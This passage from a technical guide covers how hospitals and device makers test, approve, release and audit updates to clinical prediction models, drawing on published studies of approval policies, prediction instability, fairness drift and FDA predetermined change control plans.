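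The method assumes that the test patients still represent the patients the model will serve. A hospital that updates its model because of drift cannot rely on this assumption for long, so it needs new test patients even if it has protected the old ones from overuse.

### How small losses add up

An update can be worth accepting even if it does not improve every measure. For example, a team may accept a slightly lower AUC for a model that needs fewer laboratory tests. Teams usually allow for this by setting a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss in performance they will tolerate.

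With a margin of 0.005, a team can accept an update that lowers a model's AUC from 0.800 to 0.795. If the team compares the next candidate only with the updated model, the AUC can fall to 0.790. After ten such updates, it can fall to 0.750, even though each update was within the margin. This gradual decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials that compare each new drug with the last one approved.

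The chance of accepting a worse update depends on the test. If the rule requires only that the measured difference be above −0.005, an update that is truly 0.005 worse passes half the time. A non-inferiority test requires the lower confidence limit to be above −0.005, so the same update passes only 5% of the time. Updates with smaller losses pass this test more often. With a standard error of 0.001, an update that is truly 0.003 worse passes 64% of the time, and ten such updates would lower performance by 0.03.

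### Approval policies for a series of updates

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied policies that approve updates automatically. All except blind approval use an acceptability test, usually based on sensitivity and specificity. A candidate is acceptable compared with a reference model if

new score ≥ reference score − ε on every measure, and new score > reference score on at least one

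Here ε is the non-inferiority margin. If ε is 0.05 and the reference model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, a candidate with a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.77 is acceptable. One with 0.90 and 0.72 is not, because its specificity is more than 0.05 below the reference model's. The policy approves a candidate only when the data are strong enough to reject the hypothesis that it is unacceptable.

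The simplest policies use either the original model or the latest approved one as the reference. A stricter policy compares each candidate with every approved version and limits errors over the whole series:

1. The developer proposes a candidate. Only patients observed after that date count in its test.
2. The policy assigns the test a significance level from a fixed error budget. With a budget of 0.2 for any 15 periods and one proposal per period, each test gets about 1.3%.
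3. The software compares the candidate with the approved versions, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison it fails. The candidate has to pass them all, so each comparison can use the full 1.3%.
4. If the evidence is insufficient, the software repeats the test as more patients arrive, using limits that allow for the repetition. It drops the candidate at a deadline.
5. Once a test is more than 15 periods old, its share of the budget becomes available again.

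This policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 periods to 0.2 or less. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, so a loss that builds up over several updates counts as an error. Another version of the policy adds to the error budget whenever an approved model proves better than the previous benchmark, which lets a developer with a record of real improvements update the model faster.

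The table shows sensitivity in three of the simulations by Feng and colleagues. The first two result columns give the final value, and the last gives the average over the whole run.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Refits on growing data, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Approve everything | not reported | 0.711 | 0.922 |
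| Compare with the original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Compare with the latest | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Compare with all, with an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

In the simulation where proposed updates slowly got worse, a policy of comparing each update with the current model approved about nine of them, and sensitivity fell by 0.07. Comparing each update with the original model prevented this decline but failed in the next simulation, because once the model had improved from 0.70 to about 0.80, much worse updates could still beat the original. Only the policy that compared each update with all previously approved versions did well in both simulations.

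The protection from the error-controlled policy depends on a stable ranking of the models. In another simulation, the candidate models were worse than the original model on average but better at certain times. The policy approved some of them during their good periods and ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original model. Feng and colleagues recommend using their policies only where the ranking is reasonably stable, and suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years.

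Drift also makes the original model easier to beat. If the original kidney model's AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.74, a candidate with an AUC of 0.75 will beat it. A team should therefore compare the candidate with both the recalibrated original and the best version since, using the same recent patients.

### Spreading weight across candidates when data change

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, drops the assumption of a stable population. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to approving only after repeated tests. Each strategy divides its weight among the candidate models. After each period, the software adjusts the weight of each strategy according to how well its predictions did:

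new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × loss in the latest period)

The learning rate λ averaged 1.6 in the simulations. At that rate, if two strategies start with equal weights and have losses of 0.08 and 0.12 in every period, the better one has 52% of the weight after one period and 96% after 50. The method therefore adapts slowly when the differences in loss are small.

Patients receive a weighted average of the candidates' predictions. The software can also abstain, giving no prediction and leaving the case to a clinician or a further test. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss, δ. With this option, the average loss is guaranteed to stay below δ plus a chosen margin, provided that drift between periods stays within a known limit and that labels are available from representative patients in each period. In the simulations the margin was 60% of δ, so a δ of 0.10 would give a guaranteed limit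 of 0.16.

The best fixed strategy differed across the four simulations, but the weighting method did at least as well as the best one in each when it could choose among 12 strategies. Feng also tested the method on predicting deaths among intensive care patients, using ten years of MIMIC-IV records and a random forest that the simulated developer refitted every quarter. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every refit gave an average loss of 0.075, and the weighting method gave about 0.08. The method gradually moved towards approving every refit, which happened to be safe in these data. The database randomly shifts dates within a year to protect privacy, so the real drift may have been sharper.

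The method would be awkward to use on a ward. It abstains at random, so two similar patients may be treated differently for no clinical reason, and staff have to maintain every model version that still has weight. It is more useful for showing that no single approval rule suits all kinds of drift.

### The BRIDGE rule

New labels are often scarce, and *BRIDGE* is designed to decide on one update using labels the team already has. It separates the patients used to choose an update from those used to judge it, a technique called cross-fitting. In the standard setting, it works as follows:

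1. Fit the models on 630 labelled patients and put another 1,800 in a pool, divided into three groups of 600.
2. Choose the best candidate using two of the groups, then score that candidate and the current model on the remaining group. Repeat until each group has been the judge once.
3. Combine the results from all 1,800 patients and calculate the gain.
4. Resample those results 20,000 times and find the value that 5% of the resampled gains fall below. This is the lower bootstrap bound.
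5. Accept the update only if the bound is above a margin of 0.005. The final version is the candidate that scores best on the whole pool.

Suppose the measured gain in net benefit is 0.012 with a standard error of 0.003. The lower bound is about 0.007, so the rule accepts the update. A gain of 0.008 with the same standard error has a lower bound of about 0.003, so the rule keeps the current model.

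The paper tested the rule on 12 retrospective clinical tasks, including deaths in intensive care and self-reported illness in national surveys. It made 200 decisions for each task, drawing new training patients each time. At a 20% risk threshold, when every update with a positive gain in net benefit was accepted, 453 of the accepted updates (20.0%) were false improvements. BRIDGE accepted 1,199 updates, none of which was a false improvement.

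The evidence for that contrast is narrow. The 12 tasks came from only six data sources, and all 453 false improvements came from two of them, both American health surveys. When the analysis treated sources instead of tasks as the independent units, the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). The result also depended on the measure. With balanced accuracy, accepting every gain produced 0.3% false improvements, and BRIDGE produced 0.4%. The net benefit analysis was a second attempt on the same tasks, using new random samples, after an earlier run with a different measure had failed the study's own criterion.

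The updates also differed from most updates in clinical maintenance. The current model flagged patients with a predicted risk above 50%, although the study measured benefit at a threshold of 20%. Many candidate updates only lowered this cut-off, so part of the gain came from correcting a poor starting point. On average, the accepted updates raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000. No hospital used the rule in care, and the paper leaves drift and series of updates for later work. Using BRIDGE repeatedly on the same pool would bring back the problem of reused test data.

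BRIDGE also rejected some worthwhile updates because the evidence from the pool was too weak. Of the updates accepted under the simple rule that truly gained more than the margin, it kept 80% in the clinical tasks and as few as 34% elsewhere.

A simpler method, choosing a candidate on two-thirds of the pool and testing it once on the remaining third, did nearly as well as BRIDGE. It also gave no false improvements in the clinical tasks, and it accepted 41 updates per 100 decisions, compared with 50 for BRIDGE. Using the bootstrap bound and the margin without cross-fitting gave no false improvements in these tasks either. The main lesson is to require a clear gain after allowing for chance, which a team can do without the full procedure.

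The margin also needs to be adjusted to the model. A margin of 0.005 in net benefit means five net true positives per 1,000 patients. The kidney update described earlier gained 3.6 per 1,000, so BRIDGE would tend to reject it however many patients the hospital tested. Yet that update cost the equivalent of 133 net true positives, which a gain of only 3.3 per 1,000 would offset over two years and 40,000 patients, so a margin of 0.0033 would suit that decision better.

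### Testing a correction fixed in advance

If the team writes down one exact correction before the test begins, the test does not need to adjust for selection among candidate corrections. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) describes a test for this case that lets the team check the evidence as often as it likes. Like the anytime-valid test described earlier, it multiplies patients' probability ratios together, but it compares the current model with one particular replacement.

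Suppose the proposed correction halves the predicted odds of kidney injury, and care has halved the actual odds. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, the product would reach 20, the threshold for a 5% error rate, after about 200 patients on average. If care had lowered the odds by only a tenth, the correction would be worse than no correction, and the product would tend to shrink.

The method suits an intercept update, which a team can state as a single number. For a full refit, the team would have to freeze every coefficient before collecting the test patients' data. The paper also describes a stricter version that confirms a correction only if the current model's error exceeds a tolerated amount, so that a team doesn't replace a model over a trivial difference.

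### What the rules need and promise

| Rule | Labels needed | What it limits | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with all approved versions, with an error budget | New patients for each candidate | Expected bad approvals of one deployed model within a set period | Stable, or at least a stable ranking of models |
| Reused test set with an error budget | One fixed set of patients | The chance of approving any unacceptable update in a planned number of tests | Stable |
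| Weighting of strategies, with abstention | New patients in every period | Average loss over the whole period | May change within a known limit |
| BRIDGE | Existing patients | Share of false improvements among updates accepted across many tasks | Stable |
| Correction fixed in advance | New patients after the correction is fixed | The chance of accepting the correction when the current model is right | May change, but the result describes the patients tested so far |

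The guarantee for BRIDGE is the easiest to misread. In the simulated tasks, the paper showed with 95% confidence that fewer than 3.6% of accepted updates were false improvements. This figure applies to a population of similar tasks, so it isn't the chance that a particular hospital's next accepted update is false. For a hospital that will update one model many times, controlling false improvements across the whole series is closer to what it needs, but this requires a steady supply of new labels.

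### The cost of refusing a good update

A strict rule protects patients from bad updates but leaves them longer with the current model. Feng points out that keeping the original model is not safe either if its performance can drift. In the simulation with growing data, approving everything gave an average sensitivity of 0.922, compared with 0.825 under the error budget, because nearly all the proposals were good and the error budget delayed their approval.

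With 1,000 test patients, a test at the 5% level would accept the kidney update 71% of the time. At the 1.3% level from the error budget, it would accept the update only half the time, but testing another 1,000 patients would raise that to 82%. During the wait, the hospital would miss the update's benefit for those 1,000 patients, or 3.6 net true positives. This is small compared with the loss from using a harmful update for a year, so waiting is reasonable.

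Waiting for more test data is harder to justify if the current model is deteriorating quickly or outcomes take months to arrive. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year admits another 1,000 patients in 18 days, but if the outcome is measured at one year, it must wait a further year for the results. A deteriorating model is also a poor standard for comparison, because a candidate can match it and still do less good than reviewing every patient or none. While the hospital tests a larger revision, it could suspend the model or apply a small correction that it had specified in advance. The larger revision warrants stronger evidence than the small correction because it is riskier.

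### From later patients to full release

The checks should begin with those that need the fewest resources and end with those that affect care. The team first tests the proposed update, with no further changes, on patients admitted after all those whose data were used to fit or choose it. The team also runs the current model on these later patients and compares the two models' net benefit and calibration. A random split of the same records used for development, as in the BRIDGE study, cannot show whether an update will still perform well in the next period.

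The team then repeats the comparison in the main patient groups. Results in small groups will rarely be clear, so the team should decide beforehand how large a loss in performance would stop the update, and what it will do if there are too few data to rule out a loss that large.

If the candidate passes, the hospital can run a silent trial, which *AI as an intervention* describes as running a model in the background without influencing clinical decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* places this stage after tests on later and outside data and before clinicians see any predictions. The checks would include missing data, delays and how often the model runs on patients it was not built for. Live records can differ from research data in all these ways. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that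 a silent trial also shows the true mix of patients.

Two British examples illustrate silent running, although both tested a new system rather than an update. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a length-of-stay model that ran for six months at GOSH, a children's hospital. The software made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions and stored it where clinicians couldn't see it, and the researchers assessed the results monthly. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team ran a chest X-ray system silently and used the findings to configure it and prepare its safety case.

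Results from silent running are harder to interpret for an update than for a new model, because the current version is still influencing care. If the current version prompts a review that prevents a kidney injury, a candidate that gave the same patient a low risk will wrongly appear correct. The team should therefore look separately at patients for whom the two versions give conflicting predictions, and check the records to see which of them received a review.

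The next step is a staged release, perhaps to one ward, then half the wards, then all of them. If the hospital chooses the order at random, it can compare wards that have the update with wards still waiting for it. A ward with a tenth of admissions would see about 167 patients and seven kidney injuries a month, far too few to show a difference in accuracy, but a technical fault would soon show. The updated model should flag about eight of the ward's patients a week, so 16 in one week would be a clear warning of a fault.

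The support for these stages comes more from sound reasoning than from trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, found that silent trials vary in method and have no standard form. It also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

Before releasing an update, the hospital should decide what would make it return to the old version, and who can order that outside working hours. Suitable reasons include missing predictions, a doubling of alerts, or a lower net benefit than the old version on the same patients. The old version should keep running silently during the release, with its data feeds intact, so that staff can switch back within minutes. The automatic policies of 2019 have no step for switching back, because they assume that companies will not want to approve older models again. Switching back also restores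 the fault that prompted the update. If the old model overpredicts risk, the hospital should have a tested intercept correction ready.

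## How an update changes individual predictions and groups of patients

An update can pass a strict acceptance test and still change the decisions for many patients. These tests compare averages such as AUC or net benefit, and two models with the same average can be correct for different patients.

### Equal AUC, different decisions

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) fitted five types of model, using the same six predictors, to the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in a leg vein. Logistic regression and a neural network both had an AUC of 0.84. The study classified patients at a risk threshold of 2%, which is low because a missed clot can kill. At that threshold, the regression had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 31%, while the network had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 75%.

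A hospital using the regression would therefore send about 4,500 patients for further tests and miss 23 of the 1,146 clots. With the network, it would send about 2,200 and miss about 206. Switching models would leave the AUC unchanged but change the decision for more than a third of the hospital's patients.

Part of this difference is due to poor calibration. The paper describes both models as well calibrated, but 5% of the patients to whom the network assigned a risk below 2% had a clot. Recalibration at low risks would bring the two models closer together.

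Predictions also change when a team refits the same type of model. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, refitted several models 100 times each on simulated data. All had an accuracy of 72% to 74%. For patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, they measured the range containing the middle 95% of each patient's predictions. When each refit used a new sample of 500 patients, this range averaged 26 percentage points for logistic regression and 49 for a neural network with two hidden layers. With 5,000 patients, the ranges shrank to 8 and 15 points.

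A neural network's predictions can change even when it is retrained on the same data, because training starts from random weights and processes the patients in random order. With the same 500 patients, this randomness alone produced a range of 14 points, while a standard logistic regression gave identical predictions every time. Miller and Blume call the effect comparable to that of new training data, although 14 points is less than a third of the 49-point range that new data produced. A maintainer can reduce this variation by averaging the predictions of several refits.

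### Flip rate, self-consistency and compatibility

The patient flip rate is the share of patients whose classification changes between two versions of a model. It describes one particular update.

Self-consistency describes how much a patient's classification depends on chance in the training data. It is the probability that two models, each refitted on a random resample of the data, classify the patient the same way. If a share q of the refitted models flag the patient, then

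self-consistency = q² + (1 − q)²

If 70% of the refits flag a patient, that patient's self-consistency is 0.58. Self-consistency ranges from 0.5, when half the refits flag the patient, to 1. Researchers call a classification arbitrary when it depends on such chance differences in training. Miller and Blume's decision flip rate is 1 minus self-consistency, or 0.42 for this patient.

Rank-based compatibility concerns the order of patients. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, use the same pairs as the AUC, each with one patient who had the outcome and one who did not:

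compatibility = pairs that both versions rank correctly / pairs that the old version ranks correctly

The pair flip rate is 1 minus compatibility, or the share of correctly ranked pairs that the update gets wrong. Take five invented patients, two of whom develop kidney injury:

| Patient | Outcome | Old risk | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Injury | 30% | 25% |
| B | Injury | 12% | 14% |
| C | No injury | 15% | 7% |
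| D | No injury | 8% | 16% |
| E | No injury | 5% | 4% |

Of the six pairs, the old version misranks only B and C, and the new version misranks only B and D, so both have an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. The new version correctly ranks four of the five pairs that the old version did, so compatibility is 0.80 and the pair flip rate is 20%. At the 10% threshold, both versions flag the two patients with injuries and one without, so sensitivity and specificity don't change. But C loses a pharmacist's review and D gains one, so the patient flip rate is 40%.

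Ötles and colleagues also show how low compatibility can go when the new AUC is at least as high as the old one:

lowest compatibility = (old AUC + new AUC − 1) / old AUC

In the example this is 0.80, so the update reversed as many correctly ranked pairs as the two AUCs allow. An update that raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.82 could still reverse up to 22.5% of the pairs that the old version ranked correctly.

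The choice of measure depends on how the service uses the model. Ötles and colleagues designed rank-based compatibility for services that rank patients without a fixed threshold. In their example, an older, threshold-based measure could be 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the same two perfect rankings, depending on the threshold. But rank-based compatibility doesn't reflect the effects of recalibration. Lowering the kidney model's intercept leaves compatibility at 1, even though many patients lose their review. A hospital with a fixed threshold also needs the patient flip rate.

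### Four ways to retrain a diabetes model

The choice of training data affects how stable the predictions are. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, using about 11,300 weeks of glucose monitor data from four American datasets. Their logistic regression predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of severe high glucose, each lasting at least three hours above 250 mg/dL.

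They divided each dataset into six batches by date, with each person in only one batch, and compared four strategies: never retraining the model, retraining it on the latest batch alone, retraining it on all past data, and retraining it on a random subset of all past data about the size of one batch. They ran the comparison separately for sex, age, caregiver's education and household income, so the table gives ranges for the first two measures. The sensitivity gap is the difference in sensitivity between the two groups. Lower arbitrariness is better.

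| Strategy | AUC | Arbitrariness | Sensitivity gap by sex | By age | By education | By income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Random subset of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

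Retraining on the latest batch was hardly more accurate than never retraining, and it gave the most arbitrary predictions. The random subset was about as large and did much better, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain this result. The subset probably included more people, since each batch holds many weeks of data from a limited number of people. Using all past data gave the same AUC as the subset but more stable predictions.

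Bilionis and colleagues say that training on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their figures support this for age and education, but the gap by sex was smaller with the latest batch than with any other strategy. The study is also weak evidence about drift, because the model that was never retrained was trained on only the first batch, and its low AUC may reflect too little data rather than old data.

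The patient flip rate between successive model versions ranged from 0% to 7%. Bilionis and colleagues counted a person's predictions as unstable if more than 20% of them flipped. Predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys, and 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. The direction of these differences is a reason to check the same groups elsewhere, but few children were affected. If half the participants were girls, the difference by sex would amount to two or three children.

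The study also tested software that withholds a prediction when a case looks unlike the training data. It withheld more than a tenth of the weekly predictions for 8.4% of children from lower-income households and 5.3% of those from higher-income ones. Such software therefore needs the same checks by group as the model.

### New data that only some patients have

Adding a predictor can affect patients who have no measurement of it. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, using 78,475 visits to an American emergency department. Three hours after a patient arrived, the original model used triage details and vital signs to predict whether the hospital would admit them. One update retrained the model on the same inputs, and the other added laboratory results, which were available within three hours for 83% of visits.

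Adding laboratory results raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.802. Siddappa and colleagues then listed the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk and counted the admitted patients on the list. They wrote down what they expected to find at a second hospital, then repeated the test on 100,000 stays there. The table shows the percentage of admitted patients who were on each list.

| Model | First hospital, no laboratory results | First hospital, all | Second hospital, no laboratory results | Second hospital, all |
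|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on old inputs | 18.8% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 37.8% |
| Laboratory results added | 4.2% | 38.4% | 4.9% | 40.6% |
| Laboratory results added, two thresholds | 18.7% | 38.1% | 22.4% | 40.1% |

The updated model flagged more admitted patients overall but missed nearly all of those without laboratory results. In an average test set at the first hospital, it flagged 38 of 889 such patients, compared with 167 after ordinary retraining. Detection of these patients fell in every race, age, sex and insurance group. It also fell with boosted trees, so the problem isn't limited to linear models.

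There were two causes. First, laboratory results carry some of the same information as the old predictors, so the update gave those predictors less weight. The weight on age, for example, fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Predictions for patients without results lost that information, with no laboratory results to replace it, and the pair flip rate among these patients rose from 4.0% to 5.7%. Second, untested patients tend to be at lower risk, and the updated model reflects this. When Siddappa and colleagues added only an indicator of whether results existed, the list's share of admitted patients without results fell to 9.6%.

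The update was better calibrated than the retrained model for visits without laboratory results. Of these visits, 22.7% ended in admission, while the update predicted 26.7% on average and the retrained model 33.9%. But the update was no better at identifying which of these patients would need admission, and most of them dropped below tested patients on the list.

Whether this is harmful depends on what the list is for. For each admitted patient without laboratory results whom the update dropped, it found about three more admitted patients with results. Doctors order tests partly because they already expect to admit a patient, so the model may have learned their intentions. But an alert may help most when nobody has yet investigated the patient. When the model predicted intensive care admission or death instead, a top-5% list found 22.7% of the patients without results who had either outcome,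 compared with 30.7% after retraining. This comparison is based on only about 24 such patients in each test set.

High compatibility did not prevent the loss. Siddappa and colleagues froze the original model and added a separate term for laboratory results, which kept patients without results in exactly the same order relative to one another. But tested patients moved ahead of them, so the list included only 7.3% of the untested patients who were later admitted.

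Separate thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results largely corrected this. The update's predictions stayed the same, but patients without results were given the same share of the list as after ordinary retraining, about 6% at the first hospital. They regained nearly all of what they had lost, while overall performance fell by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

Using two thresholds means reviewing some untested patients at a lower predicted risk than tested ones. This is reasonable if a review does more good for an untested patient, and clinicians have to judge whether it does. The old share of the list may also have been unfair, and keeping the total the same does not control how it is divided. With two thresholds, the list at the first hospital included 11.7% of the admitted Black patients without results, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining.

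### Fairness drift in surgical patients

Differences between groups can also grow or shrink while a model is in use. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) define fairness drift as performance drift that differs between groups of patients. In 2025, Davis and colleagues measured it in 1,739,666 operations at Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2013 and 2023.

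In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, researchers trained random forests on the 2013 operations to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They left one copy of each model unchanged and maintained the other with their own drift detector and test for choosing updates, both described earlier. Over ten years, the software recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

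The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three unchanged models. Recalibration returned the gap to near its starting size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model and made no difference in the pneumonia model. The gap in accuracy between Black and White patients also widened in the pneumonia model. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

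A model left unchanged can have a smaller calibration gap between groups than an updated one and still be worse calibrated for each group. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibration improved calibration for both, but more for men, which left a wider gap than not updating.

Men had 91% of the operations, so a recalibration fitted to everyone mostly corrects errors in the predictions for men. The software could only keep or recalibrate a model, and it monitored all patients together. The results therefore provide little evidence about updates that estimate a separate correction for each group. Such updates would need enough outcomes in the smaller group.

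### Comparing gaps before and after an update

A measured change in a gap may also be noise. In the surgical study, women had about 3,700 operations a quarter and a death rate below 1%, so at most about 37 died each quarter. With so few deaths, a sensitivity of about 80% has a standard error of more than six percentage points.

Noise also biases the comparison. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examines audits that subtract the absolute gap between two groups under the original model from the gap under the updated one. Suppose the original model has a sensitivity of 50% in both groups. The sensitivities measured in a sample will almost never be exactly equal, and a difference in either direction counts as a gap. With 500 patients who have the outcome in one group and 2,000 in the other, the measured gap averages 2 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

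If the update raises one group's sensitivity to 55%, the true gap grows by 5 points. Noise inflated the measured gap before the update but hardly inflates the larger gap after it, so the audit will on average show growth of only 3 points. Averaging over ten periods makes this estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

The method used to calculate the confidence interval also affects an audit's conclusions. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits, each with 1,250 patients in each of ten periods, and compared two standard bootstrap intervals of identical width. The percentile interval contained the true change 92% of the time, and the basic interval 85% of the time. An audit reached a conclusion when its interval lay clearly on one side of a margin of 0.5 points, or entirely within it. The percentile interval led to 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and the basic interval led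 to 376 correct and 43 wrong. Of those 43, 13 were false conclusions that the update had reduced the gap. With either method, most audits reached no conclusion, so a hospital with similar numbers should not expect a clear answer.

They advise fixing the margin in advance and reporting each group's results as well as the gap. In their analysis of census data on employment, updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. An audit becomes harder still if the owner changes the model partway through. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) treats this problem mathematically.

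### What clinicians lose when a familiar model changes

Clinicians who use a model for months learn when to rely on it. For example, they may learn that it overestimates risk after heart surgery and discount its warnings for those patients. An update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted people's expectations of a system. Their joint performance with the system fell sharply and recovered only as they learned how the new version behaved.

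Hatherley argues that updating creates a distinct kind of opacity, called update opacity, in which experts cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a patient a different output than an earlier version did. A doctor who sees two similar patients a month apart may get conflicting predictions and be unable to tell whether the model has improved or got worse. The same can happen to a doctor who works at two hospitals that update their copies of the model separately. Hatherley warns that tired users may simply trust the newer version.

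One objection is that this is a double standard, because colleagues change their minds and committees revise treatment guidelines, often without giving every doctor the reasons. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, that a small update can greatly alter a model's output, and that software affects far more decisions than one person does. The reply is weaker for guidelines, because they also affect many patients and can't answer questions, but their committees usually publish reasons.

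The problem also depends on the type of update. If the maintainer lowers the kidney model's intercept, a patient's predicted risk falls because kidney injury has become less common among similar patients. The same reason explains why a recalibrated neural network's prediction changed, even if nobody can explain the original prediction. Update opacity is therefore mainly a problem when maintainers refit complex models, which is another reason to prefer recalibration when it fixes the fault.

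Hatherley considers several remedies, none of them complete. Software could explain why two versions give a patient different predictions, but the explanations would be approximate and might sound more convincing than they should. A short "update card" could list changes in performance, training data and known weaknesses, but it would rarely explain an individual prediction and would be impractical for a model that changes every few days. Interpretable models avoid the problem, and Hatherley thinks they may often be the best choice until better remedies exist, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

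### Weighing compatibility against accuracy

Many flips correct the original model's errors. Per 1,000 patients, the kidney update described earlier avoided 50 needless reviews and missed two more injuries than the original model. If it added no patients to the review list, 50 of its 52 flips were correct. A low flip rate would have left most of the needless reviews in place.

The link between the two AUCs makes the trade-off exact:

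new AUC = compatibility × old AUC + share of wrong pairs corrected × (1 − old AUC)

If the old model has an AUC of 0.80, an update that keeps 95% of the correctly ranked pairs and corrects 30% of the wrongly ranked ones has an AUC of 0.82. An update that keeps every pair in the same order has perfect compatibility, but its AUC is still 0.80. Siddappa and colleagues therefore report the share of wrongly ranked pairs corrected alongside compatibility.

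In principle, an update could correct the pairs of patients that the original model ranked wrongly without disturbing any that it ranked correctly. Ötles and colleagues tried to train models to do this by adding a penalty for lost compatibility to the usual loss function. In a model predicting hospital deaths, this raised compatibility by 0.019 (confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) without significantly reducing AUC.

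The same method reduced performance more in the emergency department study, where it lowered the AUC of the update with laboratory results by 0.012, about a third of the gain from adding those results. It also corrected fewer of the old model's errors among patients without laboratory results. Siddappa and colleagues tried fewer settings than Ötles and colleagues, so a better compromise may exist. They also did not test how clinicians react, and compatibility is only a proxy for what clinicians expect.

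It is sensible to compare candidate updates on accuracy and net benefit first, then use compatibility to choose among those that perform about equally well. Rejecting a clearly better update because users are familiar with the old model is harder to defend, since they can learn the new version and the harm from a missed diagnosis may be permanent.

When the team compares the two versions before release, it should also list every patient whose classification changes. The list should start with the largest changes in predicted risk, because a move from 10.1% to 9.9% matters little even if it changes the classification. It should show which changes were corrections and which groups of patients were affected, including patients who lack a measurement added in the new version. If most of the new errors affect one ward or one kind of patient, the team should tell the staff who care for those patients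 before release.

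## Writing the update plan for regulators and hospitals

An update that passes every test may still need a regulator's permission. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The maker generally has to submit a new application before making any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. When it applies to sell or modify the device, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that describes future updates. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those updates without applying again.

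A 2022 law explicitly allowed the FDA to authorise such plans, although the agency had already been accepting them in applications for some time (Al-Faruque, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, 2026). The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It is final but not binding, so a maker can take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA's priorities for 2026 also include finalising guidance on these plans for medical devices in general (Hogan Lovells, *AI as health care*).

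### The three parts of a plan

The guidance calls for a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The FDA's December 2024 version has the same three parts and explains what belongs in each.

The description of modifications lists every planned change and the reason for it. It states whether people or software will make each change, whether all hospitals will get the same version, and how often updates will happen. The FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test. For example, "Re-estimate the coefficients of the existing predictors once a year" is much closer to what the FDA wants than "Improve the model as data become available," which would be too vague.

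The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the maker will collect new data and keep test patients separate from those used for training. If the maker plans to reuse test patients, it should explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about them.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what starts the process, such as a set amount of new data, observed drift or a fixed date.
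- Performance evaluation covers the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The maker compares each new version with both the original and the latest one, which helps to prevent bio-creep.
- Update procedures cover release, notice to users, monitoring and any plan for returning to an earlier version.

If an update fails its acceptance criteria, the maker records the failure and does not release the update. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

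In the impact assessment, the maker compares the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, with those of leaving the device unchanged. The maker also assesses how the changes affect one another and the effect of making them all, because changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. For example, recalibration might lower most predicted risks at the same time as a new threshold reduces the number of alerts.

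### What may change without a new application

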